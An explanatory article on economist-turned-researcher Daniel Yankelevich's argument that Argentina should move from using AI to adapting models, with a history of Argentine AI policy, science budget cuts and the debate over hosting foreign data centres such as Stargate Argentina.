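# Daniel Yankelevich on Argentina's and Latin America's place in global AI development

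## Who Daniel Yankelevich is and how Argentina has handled AI policy

Daniel Yankelevich is an Argentine computer scientist and former technology executive who researches data and artificial intelligence (AI) at Fundar, a public-policy institute in Buenos Aires. He and four Fundar colleagues argue that Argentina can help develop AI as well as use it, and that it is falling behind its neighbours because no government continues its predecessor's AI policy. Most Latin American countries likewise have to work out what they can usefully do in AI when the largest models come mainly from companies in the United States and China.

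Yankelevich came to policy research by way of business. Fundar's *Daniel Yankelevich* (2020), a staff profile last revised in January 2025, records a first degree in computer science from ESLAI, the Latin American School of Information Technology in Argentina, then a doctorate from the University of Pisa and postdoctoral work at North Carolina State University. He was a founding partner of Practia, a group of consulting and information-technology companies in Latin America, and ran it as chief executive. He directs the Data and Business programme at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires. He has also advised Argentina's science ministry and the Sadosky Foundation, where he worked on technology transfer, the business of getting research out of laboratories and into firms. (The foundation turns up again in his policy work, as an example of the kind of go-between that could bring researchers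 and companies together.)

Yankelevich has written about data and AI policy mostly with others. *Hacia un Estado Inteligente* (Luvini, Dias and colleagues, 2023), on which he is the last of five authors, sets out a data strategy for the national administration. He was also on the thirteen-person team from Fundar and a Di Tella research centre that produced *Usos de IA en Argentina* (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues), which surveys AI use in the country.

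### The 2025 paper and its terms

*Oportunidades para la Argentina en la cadena de valor de la IA* (Luvini, Juara and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument most fully. Yankelevich is the last of the five authors and the only one who first trained in computing; the others started in economics or sociology. The journal *Revista Estado y Políticas Públicas* received the text on 1 February 2025 and published it in its May–September issue, so it covers events only through January 2025.

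The authors reviewed the literature on how AI gets made and sold, compared the official AI strategies of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, and reconstructed Argentina's own policy since 2015 from official documents, academic articles and seven interviews with people in government, business and science. The interviews are few, the paper does not name the interviewees, and some of them are former officials with a record to defend. But the interviews mostly supply motives, while the dates and sums of money come from documents that anyone can check. The method suits a history of policy better than a forecast. The authors did not measure what Argentine AI firms earn or export, so their claim that the country could compete for more complex work rests on reasoning and examples.

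The paper treats AI as the branch of computing that tries to build systems that can do what normally takes human intelligence. Most recent progress has come from machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model on which many applications run, such as the language models behind chatbots. Training one takes a great deal of *compute*, or processing capacity. Developers can also *fine-tune* an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of data, such as clinical records, to suit a task, sector or language. Fine-tuning takes much less compute and is easiest with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) other people can download, run and adapt.

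The *AI value chain* is the sequence of activities from building base models, through adapting them, to putting them in finished software. *Upgrading* means moving from the simpler activities to the more complex and valuable ones. Yankelevich and his co-authors admit that the borders between these activities are blurry in practice. Some useful local models are small, and it can be hard to say whether a piece of work is a new model or an adaptation of an old one.

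People disagree about the term *technological sovereignty* more than about the others. Here it means a country's or region's ability to choose, run and change the technology it relies on without anyone else's permission. The legal scholar Ariel Vercelli defines it more broadly in a 2026 conference paper, *Artificial intelligences, their policies and regulations and criteria of technological sovereignty*, as the power to make free use of humanity's scientific and technical inheritance, and adds that individuals, communities and companies can hold this power as well as states. Vercelli says that, on this definition, a state can gain sovereignty at its own citizens' expense, for instance by building surveillance systems.

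The United States and China lead in foundation models mainly because the models are so expensive to build. A developer needs huge amounts of data, vast compute and scarce specialists, and only a few large companies can pay for all three. The 2025 paper compares a data-centre project announced in the United States, at US$100 billion initially and up to US$500 billion by 2030, with the US$4 billion at most that Chile hopes to attract by 2028. Advanced chips also matter. The Argentine Council for International Relations (CARI) calls them the key to understanding the two countries' rivalry over AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have weakened the cost argument with a model it had reportedly built for far less than comparable ones. Yankelevich and his co-authors noted this but thought there was too little evidence to conclude that the cost barrier had fallen.

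### The plan of 2019

Argentina first attempted an AI policy under President Mauricio Macri, who governed from 2015 to 2019. His science secretariat drafted a National Artificial Intelligence Plan during 2018 and 2019, partly because Macri wanted Argentina to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A digital agenda that his government approved in November 2018 explicitly aimed to meet OECD standards.

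On paper, the plan looked much like other countries' plans. Its drafters studied Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, China and Finland. They covered training, research, data, supercomputing, the effect on jobs, ethics and the use of AI in industry and government, and set objectives, targets and indicators for each theme. The text, still online as the *Argentina National AI Strategy* (2021), links these themes to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and to AI centred on extending human capacities.

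The plan lacked any means of carrying this out. The drafters said they had asked for a line in the national budget but never got one. No administrative resolution gave the plan legal force. The government presented it on 6 December 2019, four days before leaving office, and no official Argentine website carries it, so readers have to go to an OECD observatory. Participants told the authors that the consultations were broad but that the choice of what went into the final text seemed random. Carolina Aguerre and Maia Levy Daniel, in an earlier evaluation that the 2025 paper draws on, reported that practically one person had coordinated the work and written the document.

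The OECD nonetheless credits Argentina with a complete national AI strategy. Yankelevich and his co-authors disagree and leave Argentina out of their comparison. They are probably right, but the missing budget is a weaker reason than it first appears, because none of the four neighbouring strategies they accepted includes a budget either. Official standing and follow-up are better tests. Chile's strategy involves 14 ministries and agencies, names someone responsible for every action, and sets end dates and six-monthly checks. Brazil's is vague about monitoring, and Uruguay had yet to decide who would run its strategy, but both governments published theirs as official policy. Argentina's plan did not have that status, and nobody reported on whether it had met any of its targets.

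### CAMIA and the development bank loan

Alberto Fernández, president from 2019 to 2023, kept the plan as a "reference document" but did nothing more with it. His chief of cabinet correctly told the Senate in 2020 that the plan had no administrative structure or approved budget. The pandemic then dominated the technology agenda. Former officials said the government had chosen to include AI in every sector's policy rather than write a new overall plan.

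In November 2021 the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs set up an Artificial Intelligence Programme, which led to Argentina's most substantial AI proposal so far, the Argentine Multidisciplinary Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAMIA). The officials behind it believed that Argentina had capable AI researchers but nobody with the authority to coordinate them, and that too little of their work reached companies. CAMIA would bring together AI and industry specialists, offer firms workable solutions to specific problems, and coordinate the discussion of regulation. Its designers borrowed ideas from centres in Canada, Brazil, Uruguay and Chile. They wanted it to start inside an existing institution, with autonomy and with seats on the board for the private sector.

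To pay for it, the government applied to the Inter-American Development Bank in 2022, and in June 2023 the bank approved a loan of US$35 million. The money was to create CAMIA and fund three competitions, one for consortia of research bodies and firms and two for strengthening AI research. El Cronista's *Avanza un crédito del BID* described the wider programme as also training workers for knowledge-based companies and helping those companies sell abroad, with the overall purpose of turning investment in pesos into export earnings in dollars. So US$35 million is best read as an upper limit on what AI would have received.

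The competition for consortia opened in October 2023. It offered grants of up to 320 million pesos for projects in logistics, mining, bioinformatics and agroindustry, and applicants had to cover 20% of the total cost. The innovation agency that ran it extended the deadline to 20 December, ten days after Javier Milei succeeded Fernández, but never awarded the grants.

Changes of government do not explain all of this, because governments also acted late in their terms. Macri's plan appeared in his last week. Fernández had four years but secured his loan with only six months left. He created a board of ministries to design a national AI strategy in September 2023, and it first met on 9 November, a month before the handover. Yankelevich and his co-authors acknowledge hesitation within each government as well as between governments. Policies that start this late need the next government to finish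 them, and in Argentina no successor has been willing to do so.

### Under Milei

Milei's government took up neither the 2019 plan nor CAMIA. Officials called AI a priority and spoke of making Argentina a world hub by attracting data centres and avoiding regulation. Argentina had no AI regulation to remove, so the authors took the promised deregulation to mean a promise not to introduce any. In December 2024 the government held an Artificial Intelligence Week, which Milei opened. Its most concrete result was a prize of US$5,000 and some hours on Clementina, a state supercomputer.

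The loan was available throughout this period. It came too late for Fernández, but it runs for five years, so Milei could still use it. His government had suspended most of the funding for the innovation agency, one of the three bodies in charge of spending the money. As of January 2025, the government had neither spent any of the loan nor announced anything about it. One argument for not using the loan is that it would add debt, and Milei won office promising to cut public spending. The authors object that the government shut down the existing support for innovation and offered nothing in its place. It is unclear whether anyone has drawn on the loan since January 2025. If the five years count from approval, it stays open until mid-2028.

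Argentina has made little more progress on a national AI strategy. The foreign ministry's *Argentina as an artificial intelligence hub* (Cancillería Argentina, 2026), published in January, assesses how well suited the country is to becoming a regional or even global hub. It lists a robust educational and scientific system among Argentina's advantages, though according to the 2025 paper the government has been cutting that system's funding. Fundar's *AI for development* calls for a strategy that sets priorities. In a 2026 draft resolution (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026), lawmakers in the lower house of Congress asked the executive to explain its announcements about AI and about "digital twins", computer simulations for designing and testing public policies. They probably would not have needed to ask if the government had published a plan.

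Some of the older AI institutions remain, at least in law. *Inteligencia artificial*, a dossier that the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (the library of Congress) compiled in July 2025, lists both Fernández's AI programme and the board of ministries among the rules in force. Milei's government had therefore inherited a body with a standing instruction to write a national strategy. The dossier also records that the security ministry created a unit in 2024 to apply AI to its own work, which the 2025 paper leaves out. The government was therefore willing to build some kinds of AI institution, but not ones meant to help Argentine firms or laboratories develop the technology.

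### AI bills in Congress

Argentina's Congress has considered many AI bills but passed little. Members introduced more than 25 bills to regulate AI in 2024, some general and others about single uses, and none became law. By July 2025, they had also proposed a national AI institute, an AI literacy plan, rules for AI in public administration, and limits on AI-made disinformation in elections. Bills lapse if Congress does not deal with them in time, and their sponsors then have to start again. A March 2025 bill on AI and sexual offences repeats a text that the same senator filed in 2023. The laws that do apply to AI, which include an intellectual property law from 1933 and a data protection law from 2000, are obsolete and incomplete for the purpose, according to the library's dossier.

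Two further bills in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, differ widely in scope. The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* would create a single legal framework for AI, covering rights, public safety and industry, and strengthen technological sovereignty through the country's own capabilities. The narrower *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva* would promote AI in strategic industries, open up public data for training models and set up national centres of applied AI, which is close to what CAMIA was for.

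The government's own 2026 bills aim to attract investors. One, known as the "Super RIGI", offers tax benefits to several industries, including large AI data centres, as Chequeado's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) reported in June. Another followed an April visit by Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026), Milei then wrote in the *Financial Times* that he had sent this bill to Congress to attract AI investment by creating a new legal category, the "non-human corporation".

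Vercelli found in 2026 that Argentina still had no national AI law, though its provinces had many AI laws and policies. Vercelli considers these a distinctive feature of the country. They are a gap in the 2025 paper, whose history of Argentine policy deals almost entirely with the national government.

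## The argument for moving from using AI to adapting it

Yankelevich and his co-authors think Argentina's AI policy should aim to adapt existing models to particular industries, languages and public services. In their view, the country would gain too little from only adopting foreign AI, and very few companies anywhere can afford to compete in building the largest models.

### Building, adapting and integrating

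The authors divide the AI value chain into three links. Base development covers training foundation models and inventing new neural-network designs and machine-learning techniques. Adaptation means adjusting an existing model for a particular purpose, such as proposing combinations of agrochemicals from agronomic data. A firm can do this by fine-tuning the model, fitting it to a collection of documents or, if it is small, retraining it for the sector. Integration means building software around a model without changing it, such as a text editor with an AI assistant, or a tool that sends a user's question to several models and coordinates the answers.

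| | Base development | Adaptation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Very large amounts | Much less, but still specialised AI hardware | Little |
| Data | Very large volumes | Smaller sets, including good data from the sector | Little |
| Skills | Top AI specialists, close to scientific research | People who know both AI and the sector, close to scientific research | Technical staff, not necessarily experts in AI or the sector |
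| Argentina's position | No firms; some capacity for experimental work in scientific institutions | Some firms | Some firms |

The authors don't name any companies or say how many there are, but they do report public funding. Between 2016 and 2022, the national innovation agency funded 82 companies and individual developers for AI solutions and gave 17 academic centres a total of 320 million pesos for AI work. So Argentina had a small AI sector to build on.

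### Why adaptation costs so little

The authors put no figure on the compute that adaptation saves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, shows where some of the saving comes from. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix, *W*, as it is and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the adapted model uses

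*W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* have 32,768 parameters each, so the developer trains 65,536, or 0.4% of the original number. The 8 is the *rank* of the correction, which limits how complicated it can be. A low rank is often enough because the model already handles general language and only has to be adjusted to, say, the vocabulary of a hospital ward.

The cost of training falls by less than 99.6%, though, because the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory and run it on every training example. LoRA mainly reduces the extra memory that training needs, because the software keeps several working numbers for each parameter it adjusts. The finished correction is also a small file, so a firm can keep a separate one for each client.

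Adapting a model takes less computation than building one, mostly because it uses less data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). By that rule, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^17 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 20 million times as many.

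Yankelevich and his co-authors give the European figure as 10^24, which is ten times too low. They use it to separate models trained on "large but not enormous" amounts of data from the really big ones, and defend it as the point where new abilities emerge. But Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper they cite, found that different abilities appear at different scales, so the paper does not support a single cut-off. This tenfold error barely affects their argument, since a firm that fine-tunes a model of this size stays far below both the wrong figure and the correct one.

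Argentine firms can adapt open-weight models cheaply, but a firm in Bogotá or Bangalore can fine-tune the same models for about the same money. A new general-purpose model may also do a specialised job well enough without fine-tuning. An Argentine firm therefore needs something its rivals lack, most likely data that nobody else has or close knowledge of an industry.

### What adaptation depends on

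Yankelevich and his co-authors name four conditions for developing AI: infrastructure, data, skilled people, and research and development. Infrastructure means computing power, fast connections and secure storage. Firms can rent much of this from abroad, but the other three conditions are harder to import. Whether to host data centres is therefore a partly separate question.

Before a model can learn from data, someone has to collect, store, check and clean it. Some national and provincial offices in Argentina still work from paper files or keep critical data in spreadsheets. The authors complain that Argentine computing groups tend to write academic papers instead of developing technology, because papers count for more when researchers apply for posts and grants. They would change the rules and pay structure at CONICET, the national research council, and use go-betweens such as CAMIA to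 connect laboratories with companies.

Their best example of why local data matter is a tool that predicts who will get into trouble in a snowstorm. If it were trained on another country's data, nobody could use it in Argentine Patagonia without local data and adjustments. They do not explain further, but suppose the tool came from a country where most homes have electric heating and ploughs clear the roads within hours. It might flag households with unreliable power lines. In a Patagonian town where people heat with bottled gas and the only road can stay shut for days, other households would be in danger, and the tool would miss them without any sign of a fault.

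Public agencies collect much of the data these tools need. In July 2026 the national weather service and INTA, the agricultural technology institute, were among the bodies that warned about the science budget, which had fallen 46.5% under Milei, according to El Diario Paraná's *La ciencia argentina en caída libre* (2026). If these agencies stop keeping good records, Argentina will lose some of the data that would make its adapted models distinctive.

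### Skilled people as a stock and a flow

The authors describe the specialists already working in Argentina as a *stock* and the newly trained ones who join them each year as a *flow*. Cuts to science and universities might seem harmless at first, they argue, because firms and laboratories can rely on the stock for some time after the flow has shrunk. The authors accuse Milei's government of failing to understand this.

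The damage appears slowly. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 AI specialists, 100 leave the field or the country every year. If the country trains 120 a year, it has 1,020 after one year and 1,100 after five. If it trains only 60, it has 960 after one year, which few employers would notice, but 800 after five and 600 after ten. Low pay can drive more people out. With 150 leaving and 60 arriving each year, only 550 would remain after five years. Some of those who leave would have taught the next group. Private universities would be affected too, since many of their technical staff trained at public ones.

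Later figures from CONICET fit this account. Crucianelli (2026), in *Radiografía del CONICET en tiempos de Milei*, reported that the council had 11,887 researchers in December 2025, only 2% fewer than two years earlier. Subtracting the other groups from the staff totals leaves about 9,640 scholarship holders, most of them doctoral students or recent doctorates, down 12% from 10,900. The flow of new researchers therefore shrank about five times as fast as the stock of existing ones. The council's total staff fell further during 2026 and by August was 11% below its level three years earlier.

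Crucianelli also found that active research projects fell from 3,179 at the end of 2022 to 480 at the end of 2025. This is the most dramatic of the figures, but the count begins a year before Milei took office, so some of the drop may have happened under Fernández.

Pay and budgets give little reason to expect a recovery. RAICyT, a network of the heads of more than a hundred research institutions, estimates that staff have lost 40% of their purchasing power since late 2023. The network is campaigning for money, so its estimate calls for some caution, but the budget is small whether or not the estimate is right. In November 2026, Perfil's *Científicos llevan al Congreso un plan de emergencia para salvar el presupuesto* (2026) described the network's appeal to Congress. About 900 people who had already won posts were still waiting to start. The proposed budget for 2027 would give science 0.16%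 of GDP, less than in 2002. Gentil (2026), in *Ponerse la camiseta por la ciencia argentina*, put the share at 0.15% in August 2026, the lowest since 1972. An earlier law had set a minimum that was to rise to 1% of GDP by 2030, but the 2026 budget law repealed it. Crucianelli says that budgets have also been squeezed at universities, which train most of the specialists, but gives no figures.

Emigration is much harder to judge. Avramow's *La Academia Nacional de Ciencias denunció el “vaciamiento” del sector científico* (2026) reported that the National Academy of Sciences warned of a brain drain in July 2026. La Arena's *Salarios del Conicet cayeron 40%* (2026) gave an estimate of more than 6,000 jobs lost in the science system since December 2023, half of them held by researchers and scholarship holders who had left, and said the government had declined to renew 379 doctoral scholarships.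 In August, CONICET's president, Daniel Salamone, called the brain drain "false" and said there were more scholarships than in previous years, according to La Arena's *CONICET* (2026).

Salamone's remark about scholarships is hard to reconcile with the council's own figures for 2023 to 2025, unless the number of scholarships rose sharply in 2026. He may be closer to right about the brain drain, because researchers who lose their jobs at CONICET don't necessarily leave Argentina. A researcher who moves to a software company in Buenos Aires is still part of the country's stock of skilled people, and may do more to adapt AI there than in a laboratory. But that person probably no longer supervises doctoral students, which still reduces the flow of new skilled people.

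CONICET covers every science, and nobody has published a separate count for AI. The closest evidence is regional. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) found in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* that Latin America's shortfall in AI talent, compared with the world average, has widened faster since 2022. This acceleration began before Milei took office, and the regional figure includes countries that did not make his cuts. They also found that most countries in the region now offer more master's and doctoral programmes. The cuts therefore seem to have made a wider problem worse in Argentina.

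Yankelevich has since put skilled people at the centre of his case. In a June 2026 interview with Canal-AR, *La soberanía digital se da cuando tenés gente capacitada y experticia local*, he said that real digital sovereignty comes from trained people and local expertise, and that everything else is useless without them. He is also helping to build a network of Latin American AI specialists who live abroad and want to contribute to the region. If the network succeeds, the stock-and-flow picture will be slightly too pessimistic, because it treats everyone who emigrates as lost.

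### Adopting AI while debating the rules

Because technology moves faster than public debate, Yankelevich and his co-authors propose a strategy with two speeds. Companies and public offices would start using AI now, while the country went on debating regulation, bias, privacy and access to data. The authors also want programmes that the state can run and pay for, a sensible condition after the plans of 2019 and 2023.

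Soto and colleagues offer some support for moving ahead, complaining that governments in the region often put regulatory debates first and could obstruct useful technology by doing so. This is less convincing for Argentina, which has passed no national AI law, so AI-specific rules can hardly have held adoption back. Moving fast also carries a risk that the argument leaves out. Some mistakes, such as a bad search tool for old case files, are easy to undo, but a system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits can do lasting harm before the debate about bias is over. The strategy includes no rule for deciding which uses can go ahead and which should wait, so its fast half could settle questions still under discussion in the slow half.

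Many people have not waited for a strategy to start using AI. Yankelevich told Canal-AR that a national survey on AI adoption, carried out with the research group Observatorio PyME, pointed to high use in Argentina. The survey found very large gaps by age and socioeconomic level but none between men and women. Much of this use is "shadow AI", meaning that employees use the tools without their employer's direction. For staff who already paste company documents into a chatbot, a policy of quick adoption should therefore provide training and clear rules about confidential data more than encouragement.

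The paper gives the state a leading role as an "intelligent user" of AI, one that can choose, buy and use suitable tools, train its staff, and so set an example for everyone else. It describes Argentina's public AI projects so far as isolated efforts that nobody could expand or repeat, with some of what people learned lost at each change of government. It calls for a single body to keep the projects going and preserve that knowledge.

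This may be the easiest of their proposals to begin, because it needs no foundation model and no new industry. If the state buys well, it could also become an important early customer for Argentine firms that adapt models, though the authors do not make this argument. However, the proposal requires competent civil servants who stay in their jobs. RAICyT is asking the government to let scientific bodies fill vacancies again without permission from the chief of cabinet, which suggests how difficult even ordinary hiring has become in that part of the state.

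### What firms and workers could gain or lose

Argentina has a software industry that could move from using AI to adapting it. According to Fundar's *Trayectorias laborales femeninas en el sector de software* (2024), the country exports more than US$2,400 million of software a year. In two decades the sector tripled its share of private employment and multiplied its share of exports by seven. Yankelevich and his co-authors expect more complex AI work to do more for jobs, productivity and exports. Carlos Pallotti, a specialist in technology development, is more enthusiastic. In Perfil's *La inteligencia artificial nos da una oportunidad de oro en Argentina* (2026), he called AI a golden opportunity because of the country's technical talent and said that Argentines generate technology more than they consume it.

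Not all AI work is well paid, however. The authors cite a 2024 United Nations report by Berg, Snene and Velasco, which found that some stages of the chain pay very little even by the standards of developing countries, while others pay well even by those of rich ones. Low-paid work can include collecting and labelling the examples used to train models. An Argentine AI sector could therefore grow without making its workers much better off, depending on which tasks it won. The authors' three links do not separate out this data work, so a government that used them to measure progress could fail to notice that growth was coming from low-paid tasks.

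Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software on their own, are a newer threat that the 2025 paper does not discuss. *Voces del cambio* (Scasserra, De Marco and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, employers and union leaders in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. It found that generative AI had so far complemented software workers more than it had replaced them, although studies of exposed occupations had predicted heavy replacement. Some employers now expected more output. Workers were mostly training themselves, with no coordination by companies or the state, which widened the gap between those with more education and digital skills and those with less. But this research predates the agents of 2026, which can take over whole tasks that a programmer used to do with an AI assistant's help.

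The danger for exporters depends on how they charge. Suppose an Argentine firm bills an American client US$40,000 for 1,000 hours at US$40 an hour. If coding agents let its staff finish in 500 hours, it earns US$20,000 unless it finds twice as much work or charges for the result instead of the time. The client might also give the job directly to an agent. But a small firm with agents could build a product that once needed a much larger team, and sell it abroad.

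There is little good evidence yet on which effect is larger. A co-founder of The Flock, a hiring platform for technology workers, told iProUP that developers' fees had halved since 2021 to an average of US$3,000, and blamed AI. But 2021 was an unusually good year for developers because technology companies were hiring heavily during the pandemic, so fees would probably have fallen somewhat without AI.

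Integration needs the least specialised knowledge, so it is probably the easiest work for coding agents to take over. This gives firms that rely on it more reason to move towards adapting AI, which requires sector data and expertise. But simpler jobs also give firms income and junior programmers experience, so if that work disappears, fewer Argentine companies may be able to make the move.

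## Whether hosting foreign data centres would help Argentina

Milei's government has favoured a different way into AI, persuading foreign companies to build data centres in Argentina. A data centre is a building full of computers that customers use over the internet. Yankelevich and his co-authors think Argentina would gain little from hosting data centres unless it bargained for more than the investment, though they do not oppose hosting them.

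### The case for a hub

Demian Reidel, an economist who was then Milei's chief adviser, told a conference of Argentina's AI society that the country could become the world's fourth AI hub. According to El Cronista, he argued that data centres need a great deal of energy and hardly anywhere can supply it. In his view, Europe had regulated too much, China would not cooperate, and nobody knew what the US Congress would do, so Argentina could offer companies an alternative.

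The energy argument has become stronger since then. The foreign ministry's January 2026 paper on the hub relies on an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. The agency's November 2026 forecast was 1,000 terawatt-hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency also found that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support. Companies that cannot get a grid connection there have good reason to consider Patagonia, in southern Argentina.

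Patagonia has cold winds that would cut the cost of cooling servers, plenty of empty land, some of the world's best sites for wind power, and the gas of Vaca Muerta, a huge shale formation. In 2024 Argentina produced more than 124 million cubic metres of gas a day, the most since 2006. An efficient gas plant would burn about 2 million cubic metres a day to run a 500-megawatt data centre, so the country has enough fuel. Selling compute would also let Argentina export energy without the pipelines or liquefaction plants that gas exports need, because the results of a computation travel by cable. Training a model thousands of kilometres from its users makes little difference.

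The ministry counts Patagonia's closeness to fibre-optic networks as an advantage, but Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech eyes glacier-strewn Patagonia for building mega AI data centers* reported that fibre lines there are scarce. Investors may have to pay for new ones.

The ministry also points to Argentina's 142 universities and university institutes, its convenient time zone for American and European clients, and its exports of knowledge-based services, which reached US$8,927 million in 2024, or 9.2% of all exports. It expects data centres to create work for other industries, including turbine and transformer manufacturing. Politics may also help, as Miller (2026) reported in *Big Tech explores Argentina's Patagonia for mega data centers* that campaigns against data centres are obstructing projects elsewhere, but that Argentina has had no such backlash and its economy has become steadier.

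Light regulation is probably the weakest part of the case. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained, so a developer that wants European customers cannot avoid the act by moving its servers to Patagonia.

### Renting compute and hosting it

A company in Córdoba that wants to fine-tune a model can already rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Yankelevich and his co-authors say that the cost is the same whether or not the servers are in Argentina, so hosting them does not by itself raise productivity or give local firms more compute. This is a little too strong, because cloud companies charge different prices in different regions, but the point mostly holds because customers can usually choose a cheaper region.

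The authors also rank hosting among the AI activities that add the least value. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where Argentina does more than supply uranium because it has engineers, know-how and innovation. They say it should also contribute more to AI than a cold climate, water and low regulation. A supporter of the hub could accept this argument, since it only opposes stopping at data centres. The authors give no figures for the value that hosting adds, and their three-link value chain leaves out data centres, which they treat as infrastructure the chain depends on.

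They would welcome data centres on four conditions:

- The tax rules should bring in real revenue, which in their view requires taxing the property and the computing equipment.
- The electricity system should be able to carry the extra load.
- Specific rules should cover water use and energy efficiency.
- Investors should commit themselves to training people in Argentina and to buying whatever components local firms can make.

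None of this is unusual. Malaysia, Singapore and Chile have all tried to attract data centres while asking investors to support training and local research, though the paper does not report how well the companies kept their promises. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have at times stopped new projects to protect their electricity supply.

### Stargate Argentina

The best-known test of the hub policy is Stargate Argentina. On 10 October 2025, about two weeks before midterm elections, Milei's office announced plans for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts in Patagonia, with an investment of up to US$25 billion. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had signed a letter of intent with the Argentine energy company Sur Energy. La Nación (2025) reported that the centre would run entirely on renewable energy and that the first 100 megawatts would be ready by the end of 2027.

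Converge Digest described the letter as nonbinding, and officials stressed that it was not a final investment decision and that nobody had chosen a site, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI’s $25 Billion Patagonia Bet*.

Within a week, *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) explained that OpenAI was not going to pay for the centre either. Sur Energy would form a joint venture with a cloud infrastructure developer and raise the money from investment funds, and OpenAI would buy the computing capacity. A firm promise to buy would still be valuable, since lenders often finance power stations on the basis of long-term purchase contracts, but a letter of intent is much weaker than a contract.

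By May 2026 nobody had submitted the Stargate project to the government, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026). The government had approved 17 other projects under its incentive scheme for large investments and was evaluating 23 more. Darío Clemente, a researcher who tracks the scheme for an environmental organisation, thought the more generous "Super RIGI" bill could revive the project. It is unclear whether anyone has submitted it since. In September a columnist in Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026) was still asking how much of a US$25 billion agreement would stay in the country.

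A more recently active plan comes from Pampa Energía, a major electricity generator, which wants a data centre of up to 500 megawatts beside its gas-fired plant at Loma de la Lata, in the Patagonian province of Neuquén. Miller reported that Pampa began studying the idea after it received inquiries in early 2026. There has been no backlash so far, but that may change, because Mapuche Indigenous families live in the area and have clashed with energy companies before. *Argentina's Pampa Sets Up AI Data Centre Arm* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in November the company set up a subsidiary, Pampa AI, with US$19,000 in capital, which is enough for little more than the paperwork.

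Investors therefore seem interested in Patagonia, but the government's largest AI announcement had led to no application seven months later. This is evidence against the hub policy bringing investment quickly, but it does not show whether a finished data centre would be good for Argentina.

### How much of the money would stay

Emiliano Kargieman, a co-founder of Sur Energy, expected construction of the Stargate data centre to need thousands of workers but the finished centre to employ only about 100, which is roughly US$250 million of investment for each permanent job. He accepted this and said that direct employment was not the reason for building it.

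The electricity bill would matter more. At full power, a 500-megawatt centre would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 3% of Argentina's current consumption. At US$60 per megawatt-hour, this would cost about US$260 million a year, much of it paid to Argentine generators. The centre would have to sell US$2.5 billion of compute a year to earn back US$25 billion in ten years, before interest and running costs.

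In the trade statistics, those sales would equal more than a quarter of the knowledge-based services that Argentina exported in 2024. But much of the money would leave the country to repay investors and buy advanced chips, which Argentina does not make. These estimates are crude and leave out construction and any new industry that grew up around the centre. They still support the authors' view that hosting adds little local value for its size, and they suggest that taxes are one of the main ways for Argentina to keep more of the money.

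### Taxes and bargaining power

Stargate was supposed to use the Régimen de Incentivo para Grandes Inversiones (RIGI), the incentive scheme that Congress created in 2024 for investments of at least US$200 million. Companies in the scheme pay 25% income tax, while other large companies pay up to 35%. They can import equipment duty-free and get easier access to foreign currency, and the government guarantees the terms for 30 years. The law also requires at least 20% of their payments to suppliers to go to local firms, if those firms can match the market on price and quality.

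The rule on suppliers partly meets the authors' fourth condition, but the scheme gives up tax revenue on imported equipment, which accounts for most of the cost of an AI data centre. An annual tax of 1% on US$25 billion of property and equipment would raise US$250 million in the first year, about as much as the centre would spend on electricity, and less as the equipment aged. Such a tax would also be hard to avoid, because a company cannot shift a data centre to another country on paper, as it often can with profits.

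Supporters of the hub could reply that investors would go elsewhere. Kargieman acknowledged more than once that the investment would not be possible without RIGI. If so, Patagonia's cold weather and cheap energy are less decisive than the ministry suggests, because they would not be enough to attract investors on ordinary terms. But Argentina has a long history of currency controls and sudden rule changes, so investors may value the 30-year guarantee more than the low taxes. The government could keep the guarantee and tax equipment more heavily, though nobody has tested how many investors would still come.

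The environmental conditions are harder to check. Kargieman said that Stargate would cool its servers with a closed circuit that uses much less water than older designs. But the group that tracks RIGI projects told the newspaper Perfil that it could not study the effects in detail because the project was "totally opaque", Buenos Aires Times reported. Wind power at one site would need backup or storage for calm days, while Pampa's centre would burn gas and add to Argentina's emissions.

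### Nuclear power as a long-term option

Reidel told the same conference that the future of AI was nuclear, and Yankelevich and his co-authors partly agree. They call small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, a promising way to power data centres in the medium and long term. The government announced a nuclear plan for this purpose in December 2024 but had published no details when they finished their paper.

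Argentina has more nuclear experience than most countries. It operates three nuclear power reactors, and INVAP, a technology company based in Bariloche, has sold research reactors abroad. INVAP has also designed a 300-megawatt reactor, the ACR-300, which it patented in 2024. Two of these reactors could power a data centre the size of Stargate.

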